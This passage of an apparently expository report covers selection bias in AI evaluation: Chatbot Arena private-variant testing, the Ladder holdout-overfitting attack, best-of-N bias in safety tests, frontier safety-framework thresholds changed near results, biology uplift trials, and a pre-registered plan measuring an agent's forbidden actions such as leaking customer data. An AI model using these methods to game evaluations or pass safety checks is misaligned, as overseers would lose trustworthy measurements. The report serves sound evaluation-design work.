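They choose the strengths that best fit all the votes, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. They then convert the strengths to scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. A score has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents, or 11 points after 1,000 votes.

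### Meta's 27 private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking. The public records omit unreleased models, so between January and March 2025 the team also ran a program that started 5,864 comparisons on the site and asked each model to identify itself.

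The team attributed 27 private models on the main ranking to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. The paper's appendix lists all 27 of Meta's by code name, plus another 16 Meta models from a separate ranking for models that can read images, making 43 in total.

These attributions rely on the models' own answers. At least three of the 27 identified themselves only as Llama, Meta's model family, and another company's model built on Llama might have answered the same way. Still, the operators did not dispute the count in their reply. The abstract of the published NeurIPS version, also titled *The Leaderboard Illusion*, keeps the figure of 27 but attributes the models to "one provider".

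Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they show that Meta could have released its top scorer, but not that it did. The model that Meta entered publicly in April 2025 raised a different problem. Its score may have been accurate, but Meta had released a different version for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the downloadable version.

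### What the best of 27 gains

If N variants are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, all N errors fall below x standard errors with probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ is the normal distribution function. The best score therefore exceeds the truth, on average, by

E_N = ∫ x d[Φ(x)^N]

standard errors. Singh and colleagues prove that this kind of excess is positive whenever there are at least two variants and their scores contain any noise. The table converts it to Arena points.

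| Equally good variants | Excess of the best, in standard errors | Points, 1,000 votes each | Points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues looked for this effect on the real site by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Given the published confidence intervals, identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in quality.

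### Unequal access to prompts

Private testing also gives developers data. When Singh and colleagues increased their private variants from one to three, their share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. A company that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt the model receives, while a developer whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20% of the data involving that model.

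Old prompts are useful because users send some of them again. In the team's sample, 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the team trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with different shares from Arena. They used an automated judge to compare each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The 70% copy did slightly worse than the copy without Arena data on a general knowledge test, so the gain seems specific to Arena's kind of prompt.

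### The operators' reply

The operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, disputed six claims in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

Chatbot Arena's operators objected most strongly to the claim that private testing can add 100 points. They simulated 50 tests with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table above. *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that the paper's simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. The paper is also inconsistent, since a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and the main text about 50 points from 20. For equally good variants, the operators' figure is more credible.

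The winner's score is still biased upward when variants differ in quality, though the operators argue fairly that helping developers find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the standard error after 1,000 votes. The winner will score about 31 points above the variants' average, and about half of that will be luck.

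The operators also said that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. How quickly it shrinks depends on whether the old votes are still counted. If a model was selected in private testing with 1,000 votes and then receives 2,000 new ones, pooling them reduces a 22-point bias to about 7 points. Using only the new votes would remove the bias at once.

The operators replied that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can choose which of two noisy scores to report benefits from that noise.

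On fairness, the operators said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that they had published their testing policy in March 2024. But they promised to state explicitly that everyone could test multiple variants, so a small laboratory that read the earlier policy may not have known that it could. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories.

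The dispute over open models was mostly about definitions. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and objected to a figure of 8.8%, which left out downloadable models with restrictive licences, such as Llama. Singh and colleagues count those models in a separate category, and the two categories add up to 38.6%.

The operators pointed out that the training experiment used ArenaHard and an automated judge, not votes on the site. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can help on similar prompts, but not how many points it would add to a model's Arena score.

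### What has changed since

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and limit how many variants a developer could test, for example to three at once. Arena had done neither by late October 2026. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete.

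Arena now marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes" from after its release. In 2025 the operators promised a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. The new rule covers more models but has no stated threshold, and Arena doesn't say whether it drops the earlier votes. It has dropped them at least once, in July 2026, when it rescored Claude Fable 5 on four rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The entry gives no reason.

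The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the problem that Meta's entry raised. A developer that wants a score before its model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the models differ, Arena removes the score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, when the official list contained only 47.

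### How many hidden tests a lead can survive

Readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead statistically insignificant.

How much luck can raise the best score depends on how similar the variants' errors are. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so a set of questions that happens to suit one version will suit the others too. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants create as much opportunity for luck as 5 to 19 independent ones.

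Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by automatically scored tests. Of 394 leads over the next model down, 391 were not significant even without hidden variants. The top model's lead was significant and would have remained so with up to 13 to 17 hidden variants, depending on how correlated the variants were assumed to be. With a correlation of at least 0.56, the limit fell from 17 to eight after they allowed for errors in their estimates. Nobody outside the company can measure the true correlation, so the method can show how much a claim depends on the assumed correlation, but not whether the claim is right.

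### Why every answer leaks information

These calculations assume that the developer created its variants before seeing any scores. A developer that uses each score to design the next variant can exaggerate its results much more.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests like those on the website Kaggle, where teams predict hidden labels and receive a score after each attempt. Suppose the hidden labels are 4,000 coin tosses. A participant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, keeps every list that was at least half right, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists for each label. The kept lists are, on average, right slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final entry would score about 61% on the hidden labels but be right for only 50% of new coin tosses. Choosing the best of the 1,000 lists instead would score about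 52.6%.

The participant never sees the hidden labels, but each score reveals a little about all of them. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions a dataset of n items can support may grow exponentially with n if the analyst fixes the questions in advance. If each question can depend on earlier answers and nobody takes precautions, that number grows only in proportion to n.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

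Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, releases a new score only when it is clearly better than the best so far. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as 0.01, and keeps the labels hidden.

1. Set the best error rate so far to infinity.

2. When a submission arrives, calculate its error rate on the hidden labels.

3. If this is lower than the best so far by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, release it, and record it as the new best.

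4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the released score can improve only about 1/η times. Most submissions therefore reveal almost nothing. After k submissions, the error in the best released score is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

where n is the number of hidden labels. Halving this error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for submissions fixed in advance.

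To guarantee an error within 5 percentage points over 1,000 submissions, with 95% confidence, Blum and Hardt's theorem requires about 350,000 hidden labels. If the participant had fixed all 1,000 submissions in advance, about 2,100 would be enough. The theorem covers the worst case, and the Ladder often does better in practice. In Blum and Hardt's simulation of the attack, a version that sets its own step size had only a small bias with 4,000 labels. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. But a participant with several accounts can collect more answers, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

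In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) developed the reusable holdout for analysts who build a method on training data and check it on held-out data. Their algorithm compares the method's average score on the two datasets. If the scores are close, the analyst sees only the training score, which they already knew. If the scores differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the analyst sees the held-out score with some noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. The algorithm stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

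An analyst can ask a huge number of questions this way if few of them expose a gap between the two datasets. The amount of held-out data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. It also grows roughly with the square root of the budget of failed checks once that budget is large, so allowing 100 times as many failed checks requires about ten times as much data.

### The safest-looking version

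The luck that makes a model look more capable on Arena can make a model look safer in a safety test. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a safeguard on 400 harmful requests each, and the true rate at which harmful requests succeed is 10% for every version. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 7%. An ordinary 95% interval around 7% runs from 4.5% to 9.5%, which excludes the true rate.

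Safety testers usually send the same requests to every version, which makes the versions' errors similar. If the errors have correlation ρ, the expected exaggeration is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.56, the lowest rate would be about 8% instead of 7%. The similarity also makes a repeat test less useful if the developer reuses the requests, because any luck in choosing them will affect the results again.

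Trying 27 safeguards and using the best is good engineering. The developer then needs to test the chosen safeguard on new requests, or at least disclose how many it tried. With that number, a reader could apply a Bonferroni correction, which widens the interval to about 3% to 11%, enough to include the true rate. Arena collects new votes for free after a release, but a safety evaluator needs results before release and may have to pay experts to label the new outputs.

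The Ladder would be a poor substitute for a fresh test. A few hundred expert labels are far too few for its guarantee to hold. It also reports the best result so far, so if a developer's next version were more dangerous, it would repeat the previous, safer score. Both methods also require someone other than the developer to hold the test data, because a developer that can run the test itself can see every score.

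The same bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. This happens when a researcher tries 27 equally effective attacks and publishes only the highest success rate. If each attack really succeeds on 10% of 400 requests, and the errors are independent, the published rate will be about 13%. Looking for the strongest attack is reasonable, because a real attacker would do the same, but the researcher still has to measure its success rate on new requests.

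## Thresholds and biology trials at frontier AI developers

The largest AI developers have safety frameworks, which describe how capable a model must be before they treat it as dangerous and which safeguards they will then add. For example, a developer might promise stronger filters on any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine include capability thresholds, and all twelve describe how the company may update the framework.

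### What the developers fix in advance

A framework could set in advance the danger level, the test, the score that shows a model has reached that level, and what to do if the evidence is mixed. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other developers. The current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly describe the danger in words.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
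|---|---|---|---|
| Danger level | In words | In words | In words |
| Tests | Not fixed | Automated tests, plus deeper studies if needed | "Early warning" tests |
| Deciding score | None | Chosen in advance, but not given in the framework | Internal alert thresholds, which can change |
| Who decides | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | Internal governance bodies |

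Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised on 8 July, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new type. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Instead, it publishes a report every three to six months that assesses whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

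Under its early policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It also specified its tests in advance, with a safety margin below each threshold. In October 2024 it replaced these tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

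In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risks acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. Reaching a threshold therefore has less definite consequences than before.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a level. A group of senior staff then weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

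A developer may stop testing if the automated test scores are reassuring, but ask for a deeper study before deciding if they are worrying. This could make it easier for a dangerous model to pass. If such a model has a 10% chance of passing the automated tests by luck and an independent 10% chance of passing the deeper study, a developer that accepts either pass will clear it 19% of the time. The deeper study may be better evidence, but if so, the developer should state beforehand that its result will override the automated tests, whether the model passes or fails the study.

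Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds to warn the company before a model reaches a dangerous level. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it is still far from that level, the company may change the threshold. That makes sense for an alert meant to come early, but the people changing the threshold will already have seen the model's results. They could write down beforehand what further evidence would justify changing it. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several changes in the April 2026 version but objects that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

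Danger thresholds written in words leave a lot of room for interpretation. A model might "significantly help" amateurs by raising their chance of success from 1% to 3%, which triples it, or from 30% to 40%, which is a larger absolute increase. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks has a similar problem, and the critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "pretty vague".

Anthropic is right that a test written in 2023 might show little about a model built in 2026. A developer that needs new tests for each model can still choose them, and the scores that will decide the result, before testing that model.

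### Changes made close to a result

Developers have sometimes changed a threshold or its requirements shortly before applying them. They usually publish a reason, and a late change doesn't prove that they were trying to get a particular answer, but outsiders can't tell whether they would have made the same change if the results had been different.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, saying that dangerous capabilities don't fall neatly into levels. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for its next level, ASL-3, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that the main biological danger came from many people using an unfiltered model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this.

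Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The explanation may be correct, but by then Anthropic could compare the standard with the security it had in place.

Anthropic was more cautious about the test results for Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 already required a model to be "sufficiently far away" from the threshold to keep the lighter safeguards, which meant that doubt would count against the model. According to a summary of the *System card*, the report Anthropic published with Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it added the stronger safeguards.

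Anthropic reworded its higher biology threshold on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". In 2025 the threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic considers the shortage of such experts the main barrier to new weapons, which is a plausible reason for the change. But a model could greatly help a team of experts without replacing any of them, so it could meet the 2025 threshold without meeting the new one.

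Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 two days after this change, going by the date from MCNAIR, which reviews AI risk assessments. The company had probably finished most of its tests by then. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic said in a later report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The trust that oversees Anthropic can demand an outside review of these reports, but had not done so when TNW wrote. Anthropic could have helped readers judge the effect of the change by publishing its verdict under both wordings.

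The threshold for automating AI research has been even harder to define. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's tests for this had become saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to show that a model was safe. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

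Employees who work with a model every day may be better judges of it than an old test. But they have a stake in the company, and their answers depend on who receives the survey and how the questions are worded. A developer that expects to rely on a survey could choose in advance the questions, the participants and how many worrying answers would count as crossing the threshold.

Anthropic then revised the threshold in April and July 2026. A model can now cross it by making AI progress twice as fast. The July revision addressed whether "twice as fast" is relative to the past or to what would have happened without AI. If progress would have slowed to half its previous rate without AI, and AI kept it steady, it would be twice as fast by the second comparison but no faster by the first. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect progress that speeds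 itself up. This is a legitimate choice of estimand, and more data on the speed of research could not have settled it.

Saturated tests will keep causing this difficulty. Say a developer considers a model safe if it fails at least half of 50 tasks, and a new model fails only two. The developer may reasonably want a harder test, but it would be choosing that test after a bad result. It could avoid this by naming the harder test in advance and treating the model as dangerous until that test shows otherwise.

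Some results have gone against the developer's commercial interests. In an announcement about a new model, OpenAI wrote that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had therefore set the danger level and its first response in advance, but not the safeguards that would let it resume development.

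### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Methods from clinical trials apply most directly to studies of whether AI helps people do something dangerous, often called uplift trials. Researchers randomly assign people to a group that gets an AI model or a control group that gets only the internet. The estimand is the effect of access to the model.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That result didn't show whether an amateur with o3 could do the laboratory work.

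Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitate making a virus, using harmless materials. The control group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

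The team registered the trial before the participants began and a detailed analysis plan later, before unblinding. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using publicly verifiable random numbers. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

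The registered primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Only four people with AI and five without did so. The table shows the main results and when the team planned each analysis.

| Analysis | Status | With AI | Internet only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Registered primary | 5.2% | 6.6% | P = 0.759 |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | Planned secondary | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
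| Growing cells, regular attenders only | Planned supporting | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Time until success at growing cells | Planned exploratory | – | – | About 6 days sooner with AI, P = 0.02 |
| Success at a typical task | Unplanned | – | – | Ratio 1.42, interval 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Furthest step reached in each task | Exploratory | – | – | 81% to 96% probability that AI helped |

Hong and colleagues write that AI "did improve" performance at growing cells. The planned analysis of all participants does not quite support this. The difference in success rates is significant only among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. This comparison estimates a different effect from the planned analysis, because the AI may have affected who kept coming. The team also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were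 independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%.

In the exploratory results, people with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. This is useful evidence that AI helped people get started, and a reason to use progress through the steps as the primary outcome of the next trial. It is weaker evidence than a registered result, because the team could have measured partial progress in many other ways.

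### A null result that leaves room for danger

The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it, so the primary result doesn't show that the models were safe.

The trial was imprecise because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

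Whether the result is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The completed trial's interval excludes a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models, but not a twofold one.

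Before such a trial, a developer could state that a model passes only if the whole interval lies below a chosen limit. A small trial would then make passing harder instead of easier.

### Changes made before unblinding

Hong and colleagues changed two important details after registration, one of which was the statistical test. The registration named a z-test, a standard way of comparing two percentages, but the later analysis plan named Fisher's exact test. The team explained that the z-test is unreliable when very few people succeed. The change did not affect the primary result, but it could have mattered for growing cells, where the published figures give P = 0.042 (significant) with a simple z-test and 0.059 (not significant) with Fisher's test. A z-test with a common adjustment called a continuity correction also gives 0.059, so a registration that names only "a z-test" allows either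 result.

A late change like this does little harm, because the new test didn't change what the trial was estimating and the team chose it before anyone could compare the groups. It also turned out to be the stricter option.

The second change did alter the question, because it changed what counted as success in one of the core tasks. After the laboratory work had ended but before unblinding, the team lowered the standard to a fifth of its original level. It had a good reason, since it had given participants too little material to reach the original standard reliably, and it based the new standard on what its own staff could achieve.

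Blinding gives less protection here than in a drug trial. A drug company that can't see which patients received the drug will struggle to pick a definition of success that favours it. But an AI developer that hopes to find no difference can make that result more likely without seeing the groups, by setting a standard so high that almost everyone fails. The trial would then have little chance of detecting any uplift. Hong and colleagues made their standard easier to meet, but a developer's plan should set the standard through a pilot study and allow later changes only if outsiders approve them.

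### What cross-validation chose

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They compared four versions by cross-validation and chose the best. This resembles SEARCH's rule, but the analysis was unplanned, so nothing had limited which models they could consider.

The chosen model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, while the simple comparison gave 0.79. The model's estimate is higher partly because it also uses data from other tasks, in which the AI group did better. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but misleading if it helps with only some. The team's estimate of 1.42 for a "typical" task refers to tasks that nobody in the trial attempted.

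Hong and colleagues published results from all four models, and the combined estimates were broadly similar, so the choice of model among the four is unlikely to have produced the result. If they had listed the four models and the selection rule in their registered plan, readers would not have to wonder whether they had also tried a fifth and left it out.

### Adjusting for skill with a fixed rule

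An uplift trial could use SEARCH's method to choose how to adjust for participants' skill. Hong and colleagues measured biology experience and nonverbal reasoning, among other things, but nobody can be sure in advance which of these will best predict success.

A plan for the next trial could fix the following procedure.

1. Measure reasoning and biology experience before assigning anyone to a group.

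2. List three candidates: no adjustment, adjustment for reasoning, and adjustment for biology experience.

3. Cross-validate the candidates with the participants split into ten parts, using a random seed written into the plan.

4. Choose the candidate with the smallest estimated variance.

5. Average the chosen candidate's predictions for everyone with and without AI, as in SEARCH, and report the difference.

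If the two groups are equal in size, SEARCH's formula for the variance becomes very simple. Let Y_i be 1 if person i succeeds and 0 if not, and let p̂_i be the predicted chance of success in that person's own group. For n people, the estimated variance of the difference is

4 × [(Y_1 − p̂_1)² + … + (Y_n − p̂_n)²] / n².

The rule therefore picks whichever candidate predicts success best and, as in SEARCH, leaves the estimand unchanged.

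Adjusting for reasoning scores would probably improve precision only modestly. In Hong and colleagues' trial, higher reasoning scores were associated with higher odds of success at growing cells (odds ratios of 1.95 in the control group and 1.84 in the AI group). If these ratios are per standard deviation of the score, adjustment would remove about 8% of the variance. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups would shrink from about ±15.2 percentage points to ±14.6, which is like adding 13 people to the trial.

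Adjustment might not help with the primary outcome. Only nine people succeeded, so some of the ten parts would contain no successes, and a model could easily fit chance differences instead of differences in skill. The plan could state that the analysts will not adjust if fewer than, say, 20 people succeed in total. Since that total does not depend on which group the successes came from, the rule would not help anyone steer the result.

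The timing of the skill measurements also matters, because adjusting for a measurement that the AI has affected can remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys at the fifth session, after participants had started working with or without AI. Someone who has spent several days with a chatbot might rate their own experience differently. For the same reason, the candidate set should exclude attendance, the number of questions a person asked the AI, and success at earlier tasks.

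### Anthropic's own trials

Developers can run smaller uplift trials before a release. Anthropic describes several in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It compared people who had Claude with people who had only the internet, because that is what an amateur would otherwise use.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) gives more detail on the trial for Claude Opus 4. Each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through two contractors. The AI group used a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the participants' plans against a detailed list of criteria. The institute found no such trial at the six other developers it examined, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

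Having an outside firm grade the plans removes one way for the developer to influence the result. But groups this small produce very imprecise estimates. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and each group has nine people, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups' average scores extends about 20 points either way. A developer that can recruit only 18 people would do better to give everyone a skills test first, pair those with similar scores, and randomly assign one of each pair to use the AI. Most of SEARCH's gain in precision came from pairing communities this way.

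The outcome can also depend on the choice of metric. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a later virology trial. The average score was 0.27 out of 1 in the control group and 0.68 for people who used Mythos Preview as an agent, a ratio of 2.5. People with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

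A developer could set a limit on any of these figures. For example, using invented limits, the model would pass if a threefold uplift counted as dangerous, but fail if the limit were either an average score of 0.6 or fewer than five critical mistakes. A limit on the ratio can be impossible to reach. Scores cannot exceed 1, so when the control group averages 0.27, the ratio cannot exceed 3.7. If the developer had set its limit at the forecasters' fivefold figure, even a model that made every plan perfect would have passed.

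*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested novices on computer-based biology questions, shows another problem with ratios. Its headline figure, that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times. Under a limit of "fourfold uplift", the same model would be dangerous by the odds ratio and acceptable by the ratio of accuracies, as in the FDA's example of a drug with several correct odds ratios.

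This study also found a much clearer benefit from AI than Hong and colleagues did. The two results are compatible, because answering questions on a computer is a different task from growing cells in a laboratory. A developer planning to run both kinds of trial would need to name in advance which one decides whether a model passes. Otherwise, the developer could cite the laboratory trial to justify releasing a model, and a critic could cite the computer-based trial to oppose the release.

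### Legal requirements for thresholds

Developers' frameworks began as voluntary promises, but Europe and California have since written rules about them. METR quotes the main passages on thresholds. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign the code must define risk levels for each serious danger they identify. The levels must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do, and at least one must be a level the model has not yet reached.

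California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

Both rules require developers to describe the danger before a model reaches it. Neither passage requires them to register a particular test, a deciding score or a method of analysis. The European requirement that levels be measurable is stricter than California's, but a developer could probably meet it with a threshold that several tests could measure in different ways.

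California's duty to comply could make selective reporting harder, since a developer that had published an exact test and score would have to use them. It could also discourage developers from publishing such details, because a company that promises only a careful overall judgment is much less likely to break its promise than one that names a test and a limit of 10%.

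## A worked evaluation plan and the places where selective reporting returns

A developer could register a complete test even without a legal duty to do so. Suppose it wants to release an AI agent that answers email, updates records and pays invoices. An outside evaluator puts the agent in a simulated company and measures how often it does something its instructions forbid, such as sending customer data outside the company or using a colleague's password.

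Vaccaro's paper lists 31 choices that make a good checklist for the plan. They cover the agent, its tools and environment, the prompts, the experimental design, the processing of answers, the analysis and the reporting. Some are easy to overlook. For example, an evaluator may change an agent's behaviour by clearing its memory between tasks, moving an instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, or sending it many requests at once.

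Vaccaro also offers a template for registering such experiments. Researchers give the exact version of the model, copy every prompt word for word, and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. If a language model scores the answers, they also register its version and instructions, and say what they will do if it refuses to score one.

### What the evaluator fixes

In the invented plan, a run in which the agent takes at least one forbidden action is called a violation.

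| Part of the plan | What the evaluator fixes before any run |
|---|---|
| Model | One checkpoint, identified by its hash |
| Estimand | The chance of a violation in one run, on a task picked at random from the task bank |
| Violation | At least one action from a list of twelve, according to at least two of three people who read the log |
| Metric | Violations divided by all runs started |
| Test items | 2,000 tasks drawn at random from a hidden bank of 10,000 |
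| Elicitation | Two hours and a set computing budget per task, with the finished product's tools and safeguards |
| Number of runs | One per task, with no retries |
| Threshold | The agent passes only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is below 8% |

Three people can't each read 2,000 long logs, so all three read the same random sample of 500. At 20 minutes per log, this takes 500 hours in total. An automated judge labels all 2,000 logs, and the evaluator uses the human labels to correct for the judge's mistakes.

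### What the rule may choose

The evaluator may use the held-out data to choose the judge and to decide whether to adjust for task difficulty, measured by the number of steps in a solution written along with the task.

Adjustment helps if the 500 labelled runs happen to include too many hard tasks. Say half of all tasks are hard, and the agent commits violations on 8% of hard tasks and 2% of easy ones, or 5% overall. If 54% of the labelled runs are on hard tasks, the unadjusted estimate will be about 5.2%. Weighting the hard tasks back to half brings it down to 5%. With these figures, adjustment would remove less than 2% of the variance, so the rule might well lead to no adjustment.

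The candidate set has three options for the judge: none, a program that searches the log for the listed actions, or a language model from another company that reads the log. The evaluator can use each option with or without the adjustment, which makes six candidates, including one that uses only the human labels.

1. Lock the plan and the code. Take the random seed from a public draw, such as a national lottery, on a date after the lock.

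2. Use the seed to divide the 500 labelled runs into five groups of 100.

3. Set one group aside. With the other 400 labels, estimate the variance of the corrected violation rate under each candidate, and pick the smallest. If two are equal, pick the one that comes first in the plan.

4. Estimate the violation rate with the chosen candidate, using the 100 labels set aside and the judge's labels on the 1,500 runs that nobody read.

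5. Repeat until each group has had its turn, average the five estimates, and calculate the upper bound.

The plan also needs a fallback in case the labelled runs include fewer than 15 violations. The evaluator then uses the human labels alone, with an exact interval. Nobody could use this fallback to change the verdict, because even 14 violations give an upper bound of about 4.3%, well below the limit.

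Before locking the code, the evaluator runs it on thousands of simulated evaluations in which the true violation rate is exactly 8%. No more than 5% of these should pass. With human labels alone and the usual formula for the interval, nearly 8% would pass, because the formula too often sets the upper limit too low when violations are rare. An exact interval would cut this to about 4%. The evaluator would need to correct the other candidate scoring methods similarly, and then file the hash of the code with a registry.

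A good judge helps the developer of a safe agent by raising the agent's chance of passing. With human labels alone and an exact interval, an agent with a true rate of 5% has about an 82% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 6% has about a 47% chance. A judge that removed 40% of the variance would raise these chances to roughly 97% and 71%.

The evaluator commits to reporting the verdict, the estimate and its upper bound, the winner in each round, and the results under all six candidate scoring methods, so that readers can see whether the choice of method mattered. The report also gives the number of crashed runs and lists every earlier pilot and every departure from the plan.

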